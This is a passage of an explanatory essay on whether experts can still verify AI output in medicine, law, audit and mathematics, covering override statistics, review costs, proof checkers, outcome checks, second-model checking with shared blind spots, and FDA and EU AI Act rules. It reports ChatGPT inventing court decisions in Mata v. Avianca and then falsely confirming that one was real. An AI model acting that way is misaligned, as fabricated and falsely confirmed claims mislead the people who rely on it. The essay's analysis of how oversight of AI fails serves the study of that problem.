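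These experiments all predate today's models. In the same team's 2026 analysis of generative AI, described earlier, human-AI pairs still did worse on average than the better partner alone. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, which covers 52 clinical studies, likewise found that AI can help clinicians but that teams rarely do better than both the clinician and the AI alone. Junior clinicians benefited more than senior ones. Clinicians benefited more from seeing the case and the AI's output together than from judging the case first, which is another reason to doubt cognitive forcing. A 2026 meta-analysis of people working with language models, summarised in *From model failure to system harm*, found possible benefits that depended on the task, with substantial uncertainty.

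The pattern is therefore common but not inevitable. Under the override inequality, a physician who is much less accurate than the AI overall can still improve on it by overriding rarely and only on strong evidence. Emanuel and colleagues attribute the poor results of teams partly to people's reluctance to follow algorithms, and Medical Economics describes this reluctance as strongest among highly trained experts. If reluctance is the cause, reviewers might do better once they learn how often their own overrides are right.

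Review is less likely to raise accuracy in difficult diagnoses than in two-choice tasks, because rejecting a wrong diagnosis doesn't supply the right one. Suppose the machine is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and the reviewer catches a share *h* of its errors, finds the right answer in a share *r* of those caught, and overrides a share *f* of its right answers. Review then raises accuracy only if *e* × *h* × *r* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*. In one study cited in the essay, OpenAI's o3 model put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while a group of 20 internists did so in 15.9% of 302 of them. If physicians caught half of o3's errors and corrected 15.9% of those, review would raise accuracy only if they overrode less than about 5% of its right diagnoses. In a two-choice task, the limit would be 33%. Physicians who respond to a doubtful diagnosis by ordering another test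 may do better than this, because rejecting a diagnosis is useful if it leads to better evidence.

Most of the essay's evidence comes from simulations. Physicians rated Google's AMIE system above other physicians at taking a medical history, but the patients in all 159 consultations were simulated. Microsoft's diagnostic system was tested against physicians who had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. One trial did involve real patients, who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin. They reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. Because the trial compared the AI only with standard care, it can't show whether having a physician review the AI's doses would have helped or hindered.

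Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is mostly simulated, that some recent studies found physicians at least as good as AI, and that language models still fail unpredictably in some tests. Two of Emanuel's co-authors also have a financial interest in the answer. Neal Khosla runs the medical AI company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI.

John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, replied in Axios that physicians have to be in the loop, and doubted that patients with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. That may be true, but it concerns what patients want more than what makes them better. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* raises the more substantial objection that better scores on separate clinical tasks don't necessarily mean better care. In a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, a language model improved the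 documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce the rate of treatment failure. The same objection applies to the physician's review, because a reviewer who corrects the record may not change the patient's outcome either.

### When review costs more than it saves

Review may not be worth its cost even when it raises accuracy. Suppose each review costs $20 and the two kinds of mistake do equal harm. When the machine is wrong 5% of the time, the ideal reviewer with a d′ of 1.94 prevents a net 8.5 errors per 1,000 outputs, so each prevented error costs about $2,400. When the machine is wrong 1% of the time, the same reviewer prevents about 0.4 errors per 1,000 outputs, and each costs about $51,000 to prevent, more than 20 times as much.

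*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds a theory of the whole economy around this problem by comparing the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. The cost of automation falls quickly as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, but the cost of verification falls slowly, if at all, because it depends on human time and experience, and on how long it takes to learn whether a result was good. The gap between what machines can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens. The paper uses these two costs to divide work into four zones.

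| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

According to Catalini and colleagues, the first popular uses of generative AI, such as chat, images and short code, fell in the safe zone because people could check the results in seconds. As AI takes on longer and more consequential tasks, more work moves into the runaway risk zone. Companies will still be tempted to automate this work because they keep the savings while other people bear part of the harm. For example, if an error does $100,000 of damage but costs the company only $10,000, paying $51,000 to prevent it is worthwhile for society but not for the company. Checking can therefore stop being worthwhile for the employer while it is still worthwhile for the patient or client.

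Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of reviewers to shrink, because automating junior work removes the practice that produces senior experts, and today's experts turn their knowledge into data for training their replacements. Using AI to verify AI gives false confidence if the two systems share blind spots. The theory's weak point is its assumption that verification stays expensive, since it has become much cheaper for some outputs, such as mathematical proofs that a computer can check.

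In medicine, reviewing AI advice may save little time. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that in the randomised trial in which GPT-4 alone outscored physicians, physicians spent an average of 519 seconds per case with the model and 565 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. If the model saves so little time, physicians will probably come under pressure to check less.

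Where anyone can submit work for review, the volume can also overwhelm the reviewers. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, derives a date for this. Suppose reviewers have *s* times the capacity they need today, their workload grows at a compound annual rate *g*, and hiring adds a fixed share *a* of today's capacity each year. Workload exceeds capacity after *t* years, where

(1 + *g*)^*t* = *s* × (1 + *a* × *t*).

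If capacity is twice the present workload and the workload grows by 30% a year, reviewers fall behind after 2.6 years if no more are hired. Adding a tenth of today's capacity every year delays this only to about 3.9 years. Slowing the growth of the workload helps far more than a single round of hiring, which raises capacity once while the workload keeps compounding.

The formula applies to patent applications, court filings and academic papers, where AI lets people submit more. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, although one month doesn't establish a growth rate. Naito excludes diagnosis by a hospital's own staff, because the number of patients limits the workload. The formula also assumes that each item will keep needing at least as much care, but reviewers probably start to check less carefully before the date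 the formula gives. Naito cites evidence that patent examiners with less time per application search less and grant more patents, and that those patents are less likely to be valid.

### Experts still find faults in the best models' work

Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, and Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL warn of a "narrowing window to understand AI", according to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*. One reason they give is that AI systems now design and refine other AI systems. Another is that people understand AI less and less while AI gets better at predicting people.

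Horvitz and West focus on understanding how the systems work, which is different from checking their output. A chess player can see that a program has won without understanding it, and a pharmacist can find a dangerous dose without knowing why a model suggested it. But a reviewer who doesn't understand a system will find it harder to predict where it fails, and therefore harder to know which outputs to check more closely.

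Recent grading by the research organisation Epoch AI suggests that experts can still find plenty wrong with the best models' work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on work that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Staff judged the results by the standards they apply to each other. The leading models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard for an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

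Some of the same models get nearly everything right on exams written for experts. Exams have short questions with settled answers, whereas a research plan can fail because it overlooks something that only a person familiar with the organisation would expect to find. People who do this kind of work evidently still have knowledge that the models lack or don't use. Recchia and colleagues think the same advantage helped Bowman's participants.

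The grading has two limits as evidence of how long experts can keep checking AI work. Staff found many faults, but nobody knows how many they missed, because nobody had planted known errors. Staff also judged the work against what a good employee would do, which makes it hard to recognise work that differs because it is better. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the grading was more laborious than an ordinary benchmark. An employer who had to check every piece of work this carefully might decide that the review wasn't worth the cost, even though the staff could do it.

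### Which closings can be dated?

The point at which overrides stop raising accuracy is the easiest to define and, in some tasks, to measure. In a two-choice task, overrides raise accuracy if more than half of them are right, so a hospital needs to establish the truth only for the outputs its reviewers overrode. If 61 or more of 100 overrides were right, chance is an unlikely explanation and the review is probably helping. If 39 or fewer were right, it is probably doing harm. Reviewers who override 3% of outputs would need to review about 3,300 to produce 100 overrides. The hospital could repeat the count every year to see roughly when the share fell below half. If one kind of mistake does more harm than the other, it would have to weight them accordingly.

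Somebody must then decide which overrides were right, which is hard when the machine is better than the experts. Manheim imagines an AI that detects a cancer on a scan where no human can see one. A panel of radiologists would call this a false alarm and count a colleague's decision to override it as correct, so experts would still seem able to check the AI after they no longer could. Even if the patient developed a visible tumour a year later, nobody would discover the mistake without going back to the AI's original warning. In such tasks, the point after which experts can no longer check can be dated only in hindsight.

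The point at which experts can no longer tell right outputs from wrong ones is harder to date, because it depends on the kind of error, and each new model makes different errors. Physicians may reliably catch a wrong dose but have no chance of noticing a subtle flaw in the reasoning behind a diagnosis. Tests with planted errors could therefore date this point only for the kinds of error they include.

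An organisation that knows its costs and has a forecast of the machine's error rate can estimate when review will start to cost more than it saves. The date applies only to that organisation, because it depends on wages, the harm an error does and who pays for that harm. A hospital reading brain scans and a company sorting invoices could use equally accurate systems and reach that point many years apart.

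By 2017, chess experts could no longer check the machine. Medicine as a whole has no such date. In several experiments, physicians have scored below the AI they were using, but mostly on written or simulated cases, and the 2030 figure in *JAMA* is a forecast of when autonomous AI will be ready for use.

Expert review can also become useful again after it has stopped being useful. In the heart-sound experiment, participants would have done well to accept the AI's answers at first, but badly to keep accepting them after its accuracy collapsed. A hospital that stopped reviewing a system when it was performing at its best would need some other way to notice when it got worse.

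## Which outputs can be checked without matching the machine's expertise?

Checking an answer can take much less expertise than producing it, as when a pharmacist spots a dangerous dose. In *Ascertaining Learning*, a paper about university mathematics, Osano (2026) notes that some oversight is bounded and takes little effort, while some takes nearly as much competence as doing the work. Osano argues that students' ability to verify AI output independently limits what they can safely delegate. The same limit plausibly applies to professionals, and it depends on the kind of output as well as on the person.

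| What an independent check needs | Medicine | Law | Audit | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mechanical test | Is the dose below the limit for the patient's weight? | Is the brief within the court's word limit? | Do the entries add up to the reported total? | Does the program pass its tests? |
| A source to look up | Does the record list an allergy to the drug? | Does the cited decision exist? | Does the bank confirm the balance? | Does the library contain the function the code calls? |
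| A later outcome | Does the biopsy find cancer? | Does the court rule as predicted? | Do the customers pay what they owe? | Does the program crash in use? |
| Full expert judgement | Does the operation suit this patient? | Should the client settle? | Do the accounts give a fair picture of the company? | Does the design meet the users' needs? |

A single document usually contains several kinds of claim. If a language model drafts a hospital discharge letter, a program can compare the doses with their limits, a nurse can look up the allergies, and a readmission a week later may reveal a mistake. But only somebody who knows the patient can judge whether they will cope at home. Expert time is expensive, so it makes sense to use cheaper checks wherever they work and keep the experts for the rest.

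*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks the checks available for AI systems that do scientific research. Formal proof comes first, followed by tests a computer can run and physical experiments. Human judgement is in the bottom group, along with the opinion of another model. The most reliable checks tend to apply to the fewest claims.

### How a proof checker works

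Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems write mathematical statements and their proofs. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, they can write the numbers as 2*a* and 2*b*, add them, and rewrite the sum as 2(*a* + *b*), which is even by definition. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows by fixed rules from the definitions, axioms and earlier results, and rejects the proof if any step fails.

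According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), Lean's developers kept the kernel small so that people can audit it. The kernel applies the same rules whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a language model can produce nonsense without doing harm, because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the model has to try again.

In November 2026 this kind of check let mathematicians accept a result that few of them had read. The result concerns polytopes, shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. On a cube, one can get from any corner to any other along at most three edges. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture, as Kalai explains in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (2026), said that the number of edges needed on any polytope is at most some polynomial (a formula such as *n*²*d*³) in the number of sides *n* and the number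 of dimensions *d*. Kalai had run a public collaboration on the problem in 2010. On 24 November OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof, which constructs polytopes where getting between some corners takes more edges than any such polynomial allows.

Nobody could check the claimed solution to the polynomial Hirsch conjecture by building one of the polytopes and counting its edges. The smallest has 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions, according to an AI consulted by the optimisation researcher Huiberts in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. Huiberts had not looked at the proof, but wrote, "I see they have a Lean certificate so I believe the claim."

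Someone who knows the subject still has to read the formal statement and confirm that it defines polytopes, edges and distances in the usual way and rules out every polynomial. That person doesn't need to be able to find the proof themselves.

### What people still have to verify

The kernel can't check whether a statement means what its author intended. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. If an AI omits the word "positive" and allows zero, it can produce a valid proof that the resulting statement is false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³.

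Real mistakes are harder to see. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a formal result about the physics of gases that the proof checker Lean had accepted. A human reviewer noticed that the statement was about a class of functions containing only the zero function, so it was true but trivial.

Such mistakes may be common. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit a collection of 161 programming tasks, each with a formal specification of what the program should do. They found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of the tasks, although the collection's creators had accepted every one.

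Reviewers may be able to compare the statement of a well-known theorem with a trusted version. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote a complete, 13-million-line Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days. Nobody needed to read every line to trust the result, because Anthropic used a program to confirm that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. A new theorem has no such reference, so people have to read the definitions themselves. A tool described in *Lean Atlas* (2026) shortens this reading by keeping only the definitions that can change what the theorem means.

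A Lean proof also establishes only its own statement, not the claims in papers published alongside it. In December 2026 OpenAI disproved a conjecture about four-dimensional spheres with a Lean proof that a single counterexample exists. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that the accompanying papers argue there are infinitely many, which the Lean proof does not cover. The main paper's argument also differs from the Lean proof. In such cases the written argument could contain a mistake even though the formal one is correct, as *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) discusses at length.

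### Proofs about software

Proof checkers also work on software, because engineers can state some requirements exactly. Anthropic and its partner Theorem report in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines, far more than any team could review by hand.

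Engineers had already written fuzz tests, which run these libraries on large numbers of generated inputs to see whether any cause a crash. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Anthropic expressed the tests' expected results as formal statements about the compiled programs. Claude then wrote proofs of these statements, and a proof checker called Rocq verified them. The proofs cover all inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, whereas a fuzz test can try only some of the possible inputs.

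The guarantee is that 239 test programs built from the libraries will not crash, misuse memory or fail any of their built-in checks, provided the real computer behaves like the simplified one in the proof. It doesn't rule out other bugs. A dose calculator with the same kind of guarantee could still recommend twice the right dose.

Even a proof about the dose would depend on assumptions. If engineers proved that a program never exceeds the maximum dose per kilogram, a nurse who entered the patient's weight in pounds could still more than double the dose. An Ethereum Foundation review of SP1, another verified system, gives a careful list of assumptions, including the correctness of Lean's kernel, the translation of the official processor specification, and certain lookup tables. Any professional who relies on a "formally verified" product should probably ask for such a list.

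A proof checker can't verify most professional advice, because nobody can state formally what makes, for example, a diagnosis right for a particular patient.

### Comparing predictions with outcomes

A biopsy can settle whether the machine or the physician was right about a tumour. Comparing thousands of predictions with their outcomes can also reveal a fault that no single reviewer would notice. However, if a program's estimates of cancer risk for 10,000 patients add up to 200 cancers, and biopsies and follow-up find 220, the difference could be due to chance.

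But suppose 1,000 of the patients went through a new scanner. The program predicted 20 cancers among them, and the hospital found 40. If the program's estimates were right, 40 or more cancers would occur less than once in 10,000 times, so the program probably misjudges images from the new scanner. A radiologist who read only 50 of these scans might find two cancers where the estimates predicted one, but two or more would turn up by chance about a quarter of the time even if the estimates were right.

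The analyst making this comparison doesn't need to know how to read a scan, but does have to think of separating the scanners. If they compare dozens of groups, a few will look abnormal by chance. Auditors can use the same method on a program that predicts unpaid customer debts, by comparing its past predictions with the losses in later audited accounts. A small but consistent underestimate for one type of customer would show up across thousands of debts, though not in any single one.

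Outcome checks have several weaknesses:

- **Delay.** A missed cancer may take years to become apparent. If the developer updates the program every six months, the hospital will learn about a version it no longer uses.
- **Missing outcomes.** Hospitals rarely take biopsies from patients whom the software has cleared. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have cancer, and the software flags 500 patients, including 80 of the 100. If only flagged patients have biopsies, the hospital finds 80 cancers and the software seems to have missed none. Re-examining a random tenth of the cleared patients would reveal only about two of the 20 missed cancers. In law, a prediction of how a court will rule goes untested whenever the parties settle.
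- **Treatment that changes the outcome.** Suppose a program correctly gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk of deteriorating, and treatment halves that risk. Only about 20 deteriorate, so the program seems to have exaggerated the danger. A wrong prediction can also make itself come true. If a program wrongly predicts that a patient with a brain injury won't recover, and the doctors withdraw life support, the patient's death will count as a correct prediction.

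A hospital can solve part of the treatment problem by showing clinicians the predictions for only a random half of the patients. Comparing the two halves shows whether the advice improves patients' outcomes, but not which predictions were right. The experiment is ethical only while nobody knows whether the advice helps.

The outcome may also be uncertain. Ding and colleagues give the example of A-Lab, an automated laboratory reported to have made dozens of new compounds. Later scrutiny raised doubts about how it had identified them. Pathologists also sometimes disagree about a biopsy.

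### Asking a second model

A second AI model can check an output within seconds, before anyone acts on it. This helps less if the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, the second misses 10% of the errors that got past the first, so together they miss 1%. If they miss exactly the same errors, together they still miss 10%.

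| Share of the first checker's misses that the second also misses | Errors missed by both, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 10 |
| 40% | 40 |
| 100% (same misses) | 100 |

Different models are unlikely to be fully independent, because some errors are hard for every model to catch and developers train their models on much of the same text. In Litvak's test of AI peer review, for instance, every system missed the same seven omissions. Catalini and colleagues argue that shared blind spots are a risk, but they don't measure how large the overlap is.

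A hospital can measure the overlap for its own checkers, though doing so takes a lot of work. If it planted 200 errors, the first checker would miss about 20. If the second checker missed eight of those 20, the overlap would be 40%, but with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be from about 19% to 64%.

The checker can also make some of the same mistakes as the system it checks, and tests with planted errors may understate this danger. Ding and colleagues describe ChemCrow, an AI system for chemistry based on GPT-4. Its developers reported that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when evaluating them.

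Giving the second model different evidence, such as the patient's original record instead of a summary, should help. A mechanical test or a lookup may help more, because a program that compares a dose with a table fails for different reasons than a language model does.

More checkers also mean more false alarms. If two independent checkers each wrongly flag 5% of correct answers, and staff review everything that either one flags, they will review almost 10% of the correct answers.

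### Does the treatment suit this patient?

Some judgements are beyond all of these checks. For the 77-year-old with the narrowed heart valve, another test may settle how severe the narrowing is, and a program can check the dose of every drug. But whether to replace the valve also depends on how frail the patient is and how they weigh the risks of an operation against years of breathlessness.

One patient's outcome can't show whether the machine's advice was right, because nobody sees what would have happened after the other choice. Thousands of outcomes can show whether similar patients do better on average with a new valve, but researchers can match patients only on traits that somebody recorded. A second model that reads the same record also lacks any facts missing from it.

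The patient is the best source for many of these facts. A physician can use what the patient says without being more expert on heart valves than the machine, but needs to know which facts would change the advice and ask about them. For example, a patient who cares for a disabled spouse might reasonably postpone an operation that most people with the same scan should have soon.

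## What do laws and professional rules ask of the person who signs?

Some lawmakers treat the professional's check as a substitute for the government's own. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016 Congress exempted some clinical decision support from this regulation, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). One condition of the exemption is that a health professional can check the advice.

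### Software that a physician can check

To qualify for the exemption, software must meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as the electrical pattern of a heartbeat. It must work from medical information, such as symptoms, laboratory results or clinical guidelines. It must support or advise a health professional, not a patient. Its purpose must be to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

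Programs that read mammograms, heart tracings or colonoscopy video are therefore medical devices. But the FDA lists drug-interaction warnings, like those that misled the medical students in the prescribing experiment, among its examples of software that can be exempt.

The FDA's current guidance, issued on 29 January 2026, recommends ways for developers to make independent review possible. They should name the intended users and patients, list the information the software needs, and describe in plain language how they built and tested it. The software should also flag missing or corrupted patient data. Software for urgent decisions fails the legal test because the physician is unlikely to have time to review its advice. The guidance isn't binding, and developers may meet the test in other ways.

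The test depends on what the developer intends the physician to be able to do, not on how often physicians catch mistakes. The FDA notes that some developers may need to test whether their design is usable, but it doesn't ask them to test whether physicians catch errors planted in the software's output. A developer could therefore describe the data and methods well and still sell software whose errors most physicians miss.

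The test also does little about omission errors, although the FDA includes them in its definition of automation bias. When software fails to warn about a dangerous prescription, it makes no recommendation whose basis the physician could review.

### What the FDA changed in 2026

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA warned that people may be more likely to accept a single answer than to choose critically from a list. It therefore treated software that gave one specific diagnosis, treatment or risk score as a device. In 2026 it still counted such software as a device, but said it would not enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

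| Software | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks several treatments for a known disease | Can be exempt | Can be exempt |
| Recommends one antibiotic, based on symptoms and history | Device | No enforcement if only one option is appropriate |
| Estimates the long-term risk of heart disease from routine data | Device | No enforcement if only one output is appropriate |
| Raises an alarm about possible sepsis | Device | Device |
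| Marks suspicious spots on a mammogram | Device | Device |

The new text drops the warning about single answers. Its passage on automation bias now mainly concerns urgent decisions, and the only research it cites is a 2004 conference paper. Faruq and Deoras of the FDA explain in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a presentation on the new rules, that urgency still counts, but now as part of the test of independent review.

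One argument for the change is that when a patient's condition has only one sensible treatment, developers who add inferior options just to avoid regulation make the software worse. But the software may have to judge whether there is only one sensible option. In one of the FDA's examples, a program lists several possible diagnoses, or just one when the others are "highly improbable". If the program is confident in a wrong diagnosis, the physician sees only that one, when a list would have helped most.

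### Europe's duty to be aware of automation bias

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, which include most medical AI. Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the company that supplies such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The company must enable those people to understand the system's limits, to interpret its output and disregard or override it, and to "remain aware" of automation bias.

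The organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, has separate duties. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it seems to present a risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Depending on what they record, these logs might help a hospital count overrides, but not tell which were right.

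Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They criticise it for requiring only the supplier to make reviewers aware of automation bias, when the bias arises in the hospital, where workload, tiredness and training all affect it. The supplier controls the screen and the instructions, but can't give a radiologist more time for each scan.

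Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that suppliers may treat the duty as met once the manual mentions automation bias. They argue that courts and regulators should instead require measures that make the bias less likely. The experiments support this argument, since Skitka's students followed wrong instructions even though they knew the aid could err.

Enforcement would be difficult under either reading, because one wrong decision doesn't prove automation bias. To prove it, a regulator would have to test reviewers with and without the system. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards accompanying the Act should refer to current research on the bias.

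A supplier that wanted to protect itself could also warn that every output might be wrong, which might lead reviewers to reject more correct answers. The hospital and its patients would suffer from those mistakes. Article 14 doesn't mention the risk that reviewers will rely on a system too little.

The Act requires a more demanding check for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border control. The Act does not require two people to confirm a diagnosis in this way.

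### When do the European duties start?

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties, which hospitals had expected to apply from August 2026 or August 2027, depending on the type of system. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as some in education and migration, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need outside safety approval. The law firm Taylor Wessing places the vast majority of AI medical devices in the second group.

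The duties apply to a system put on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A private clinic could therefore keep using an old diagnostic program without ever coming under these oversight rules, though the separate law on medical devices would still apply.

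The medical duties could change again before 2028. The Commission has proposed making medical-device law the main framework for medical AI products, so that the AI Act would apply only to a limited extent. Hospitals may need the extra time. *The EU AI Act* (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for their obligations. Breaking the rules for high-risk systems can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

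The same amendments weakened a training duty that already applied. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who worked with AI understood it sufficiently. They now have to "take measures to support" this understanding, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Legislators cited the burden on companies, especially small ones, as the reason for the change.

The requirement for competent overseers remains, but the Act doesn't define competence or explain how a hospital should test or maintain it. A radiologist who was competent when the hospital installed the software might be much less so after five years of relying on it. Laux and Ruschemeier quote an opinion in which the European Parliament warned that people who oversee AI miss opportunities to gain experience and refine their skills, but the final Act doesn't include that warning.

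### What professional bodies demand

Professional bodies mostly apply their existing rules to AI. The Federation of State Medical Boards' 2024 policy holds physicians responsible for how they respond to AI advice. A physician who follows the advice should be able to explain why, and following it without a reason may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. A physician who departs from the advice should document the reason. The General Medical Council, which licenses doctors in the UK, also holds them responsible for the decisions they make with AI and expects them to work within their competence.

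These rules make it harder for a physician to blame the software, but they don't specify how much checking is enough. A physician can also give a plausible reason for accepting a wrong diagnosis, especially when a language model has already written that reason.

The American Bar Association's ethics committee advised in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, that how much a lawyer must check an AI tool's output depends on the tool and the task. Lawyers must check everything they submit to a court, including the citations. But a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many contracts need not read them all if the lawyer has already checked the tool's summaries against a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate.

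Checking a sample is a sensible use of limited time, but the sample has to be large enough. If a lawyer checks 50 summaries and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still plausibly be almost 6%, or nearly 60 wrong summaries among 1,000 contracts. The lawyer must also be able to recognise a wrong summary, and the remaining contracts must resemble the ones in the sample. That many errors might be tolerable in a first search for relevant documents, but not in a review meant to find every contract with a particular penalty clause.

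In June 2025 the Financial Reporting Council, the UK's audit regulator, published a review of how the six largest audit firms approve automated tools, including AI. The firms had procedures for approving a tool before auditors could use it, but they generally did not measure how the tools affected audit quality. Some tracked how often staff used the tools, which is little evidence of whether auditors caught more misstatements. The partner who signs an audit opinion is responsible for the work whichever tools the team used, even if the firm has never measured their effect.

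### Lawyers who cite invented cases

Confirming that a court decision exists is one of the easiest checks in any profession, but lawyers still skip it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, the lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against an airline, and it supplied six decisions that did not exist. When Schwartz asked whether one of them was real, ChatGPT answered yes. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing without reading the cases. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

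Schwartz tried to check, but he asked the system that had made the mistake. LoDuca relied on Schwartz. Either of them could have exposed the problem within minutes by searching a legal database.

Two years later, the High Court in London heard a case in which 18 of the 45 decisions cited did not exist. The solicitor had relied on research the client did with AI, whereas clients usually rely on their solicitor's research. In September 2025 a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of 23 case quotations were invented. It refused to award costs to the other side, whose lawyers had not reported the invented quotations to the court.

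Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher who keeps a public database of court cases involving citations invented by AI, had recorded more than 500 worldwide before the end of 2025. Many involved people without a lawyer. The count includes only the inventions that somebody noticed, and nobody knows how many filings written with AI contained none, so it can't show what share of lawyers fail to check.

Still, the cases show that personal responsibility doesn't guarantee even an easy check. The lawyers had signed their names, faced fines and public embarrassment, and in the later cases could have read about *Mata* in the news. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama concluded that fines were not deterring lawyers enough and removed three lawyers from a case.

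Invented citations are also unusually easy to punish, because nobody can dispute that a case doesn't exist. If a language model cites a real decision but overlooks a stronger one that favours the other side, the lawyer may lose the case without anyone learning why. A court could struggle to tell whether the lawyer had failed to check or had made a reasonable judgement. Lawyers are therefore probably least likely to be punished for the errors that take the most skill to find.

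### Blame without detection

Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, object to making medical AI safe by asking clinicians to watch it closely. They propose designing the work to help clinicians stay vigilant, because people's vigilance is unreliable. Experiments largely support their view, though the designs tested so far have had mixed results.

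*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) argues that requiring a clinician's review shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. In its example, an endocrinologist examines a thyroid lump by ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If the doctor accepts the AI's answer, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If the doctor overrides it, they have to document and justify the decision, and may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the AI was right.

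The choice that lowers the doctor's legal risk may therefore raise the patient's medical risk. Suppose an experienced doctor disagrees with such a flag in 100 patients, and 2 of them have cancer. Following every flag would mean 98 unnecessary biopsies to find two cancers, and some thyroid cancers grow so slowly that finding them early does little good. Most of the 98 patients would never complain, but either of the other two might sue if the doctor had overridden the flag. A doctor who worries about liability has good reason to order all 100 biopsies. The hospital's records would then show that the doctor almost never overrides the AI, even though the doctor can recognize which flags are probably wrong.

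Documentation rules can add to the pressure to agree with the AI. Under the state medical boards' policy, physicians should have a reason for following the AI's advice, but they should write down their reason if they depart from it. That record may protect them later, but on a busy day, having to write it makes agreeing quicker.

Those who want developers to bear more of the liability can argue that developers control how often the software errs and can compare its results across many hospitals, while a single doctor can do neither. Opponents can argue that the doctor sees the patient, and that a doctor who was never liable for mistakes might stop checking. Each argument seems right for a different kind of error. A doctor who overlooks an allergy recorded in the patient's notes could easily have prevented the harm, but it makes little sense to hold a doctor responsible for a flaw that only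 a comparison of thousands of scans would reveal.

American law exempts some software from FDA review before doctors use it, because doctors are supposed to be able to check the advice themselves. If they can't, perhaps nobody outside the company that made the software has tested it.

### Testing AI to work without a specialist

The legal scholar W. Nicholson Price II argues that regulators should stop relying on clinicians to check AI results. In an interview with Michigan Law, he says clinicians are often ineffective at this and often unavailable. For instance, AI could bring eye care to places without an ophthalmologist, but not if an ophthalmologist has to confirm every result.

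The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* summarises Price's proposal. As long as clinicians review AI, hospitals should tell them exactly what to check and give them training and support. In the longer term, the FDA and medical organisations should test how well AI performs with minimal clinician oversight in the kinds of places where people would use it. After release, experts would audit random samples of its output.

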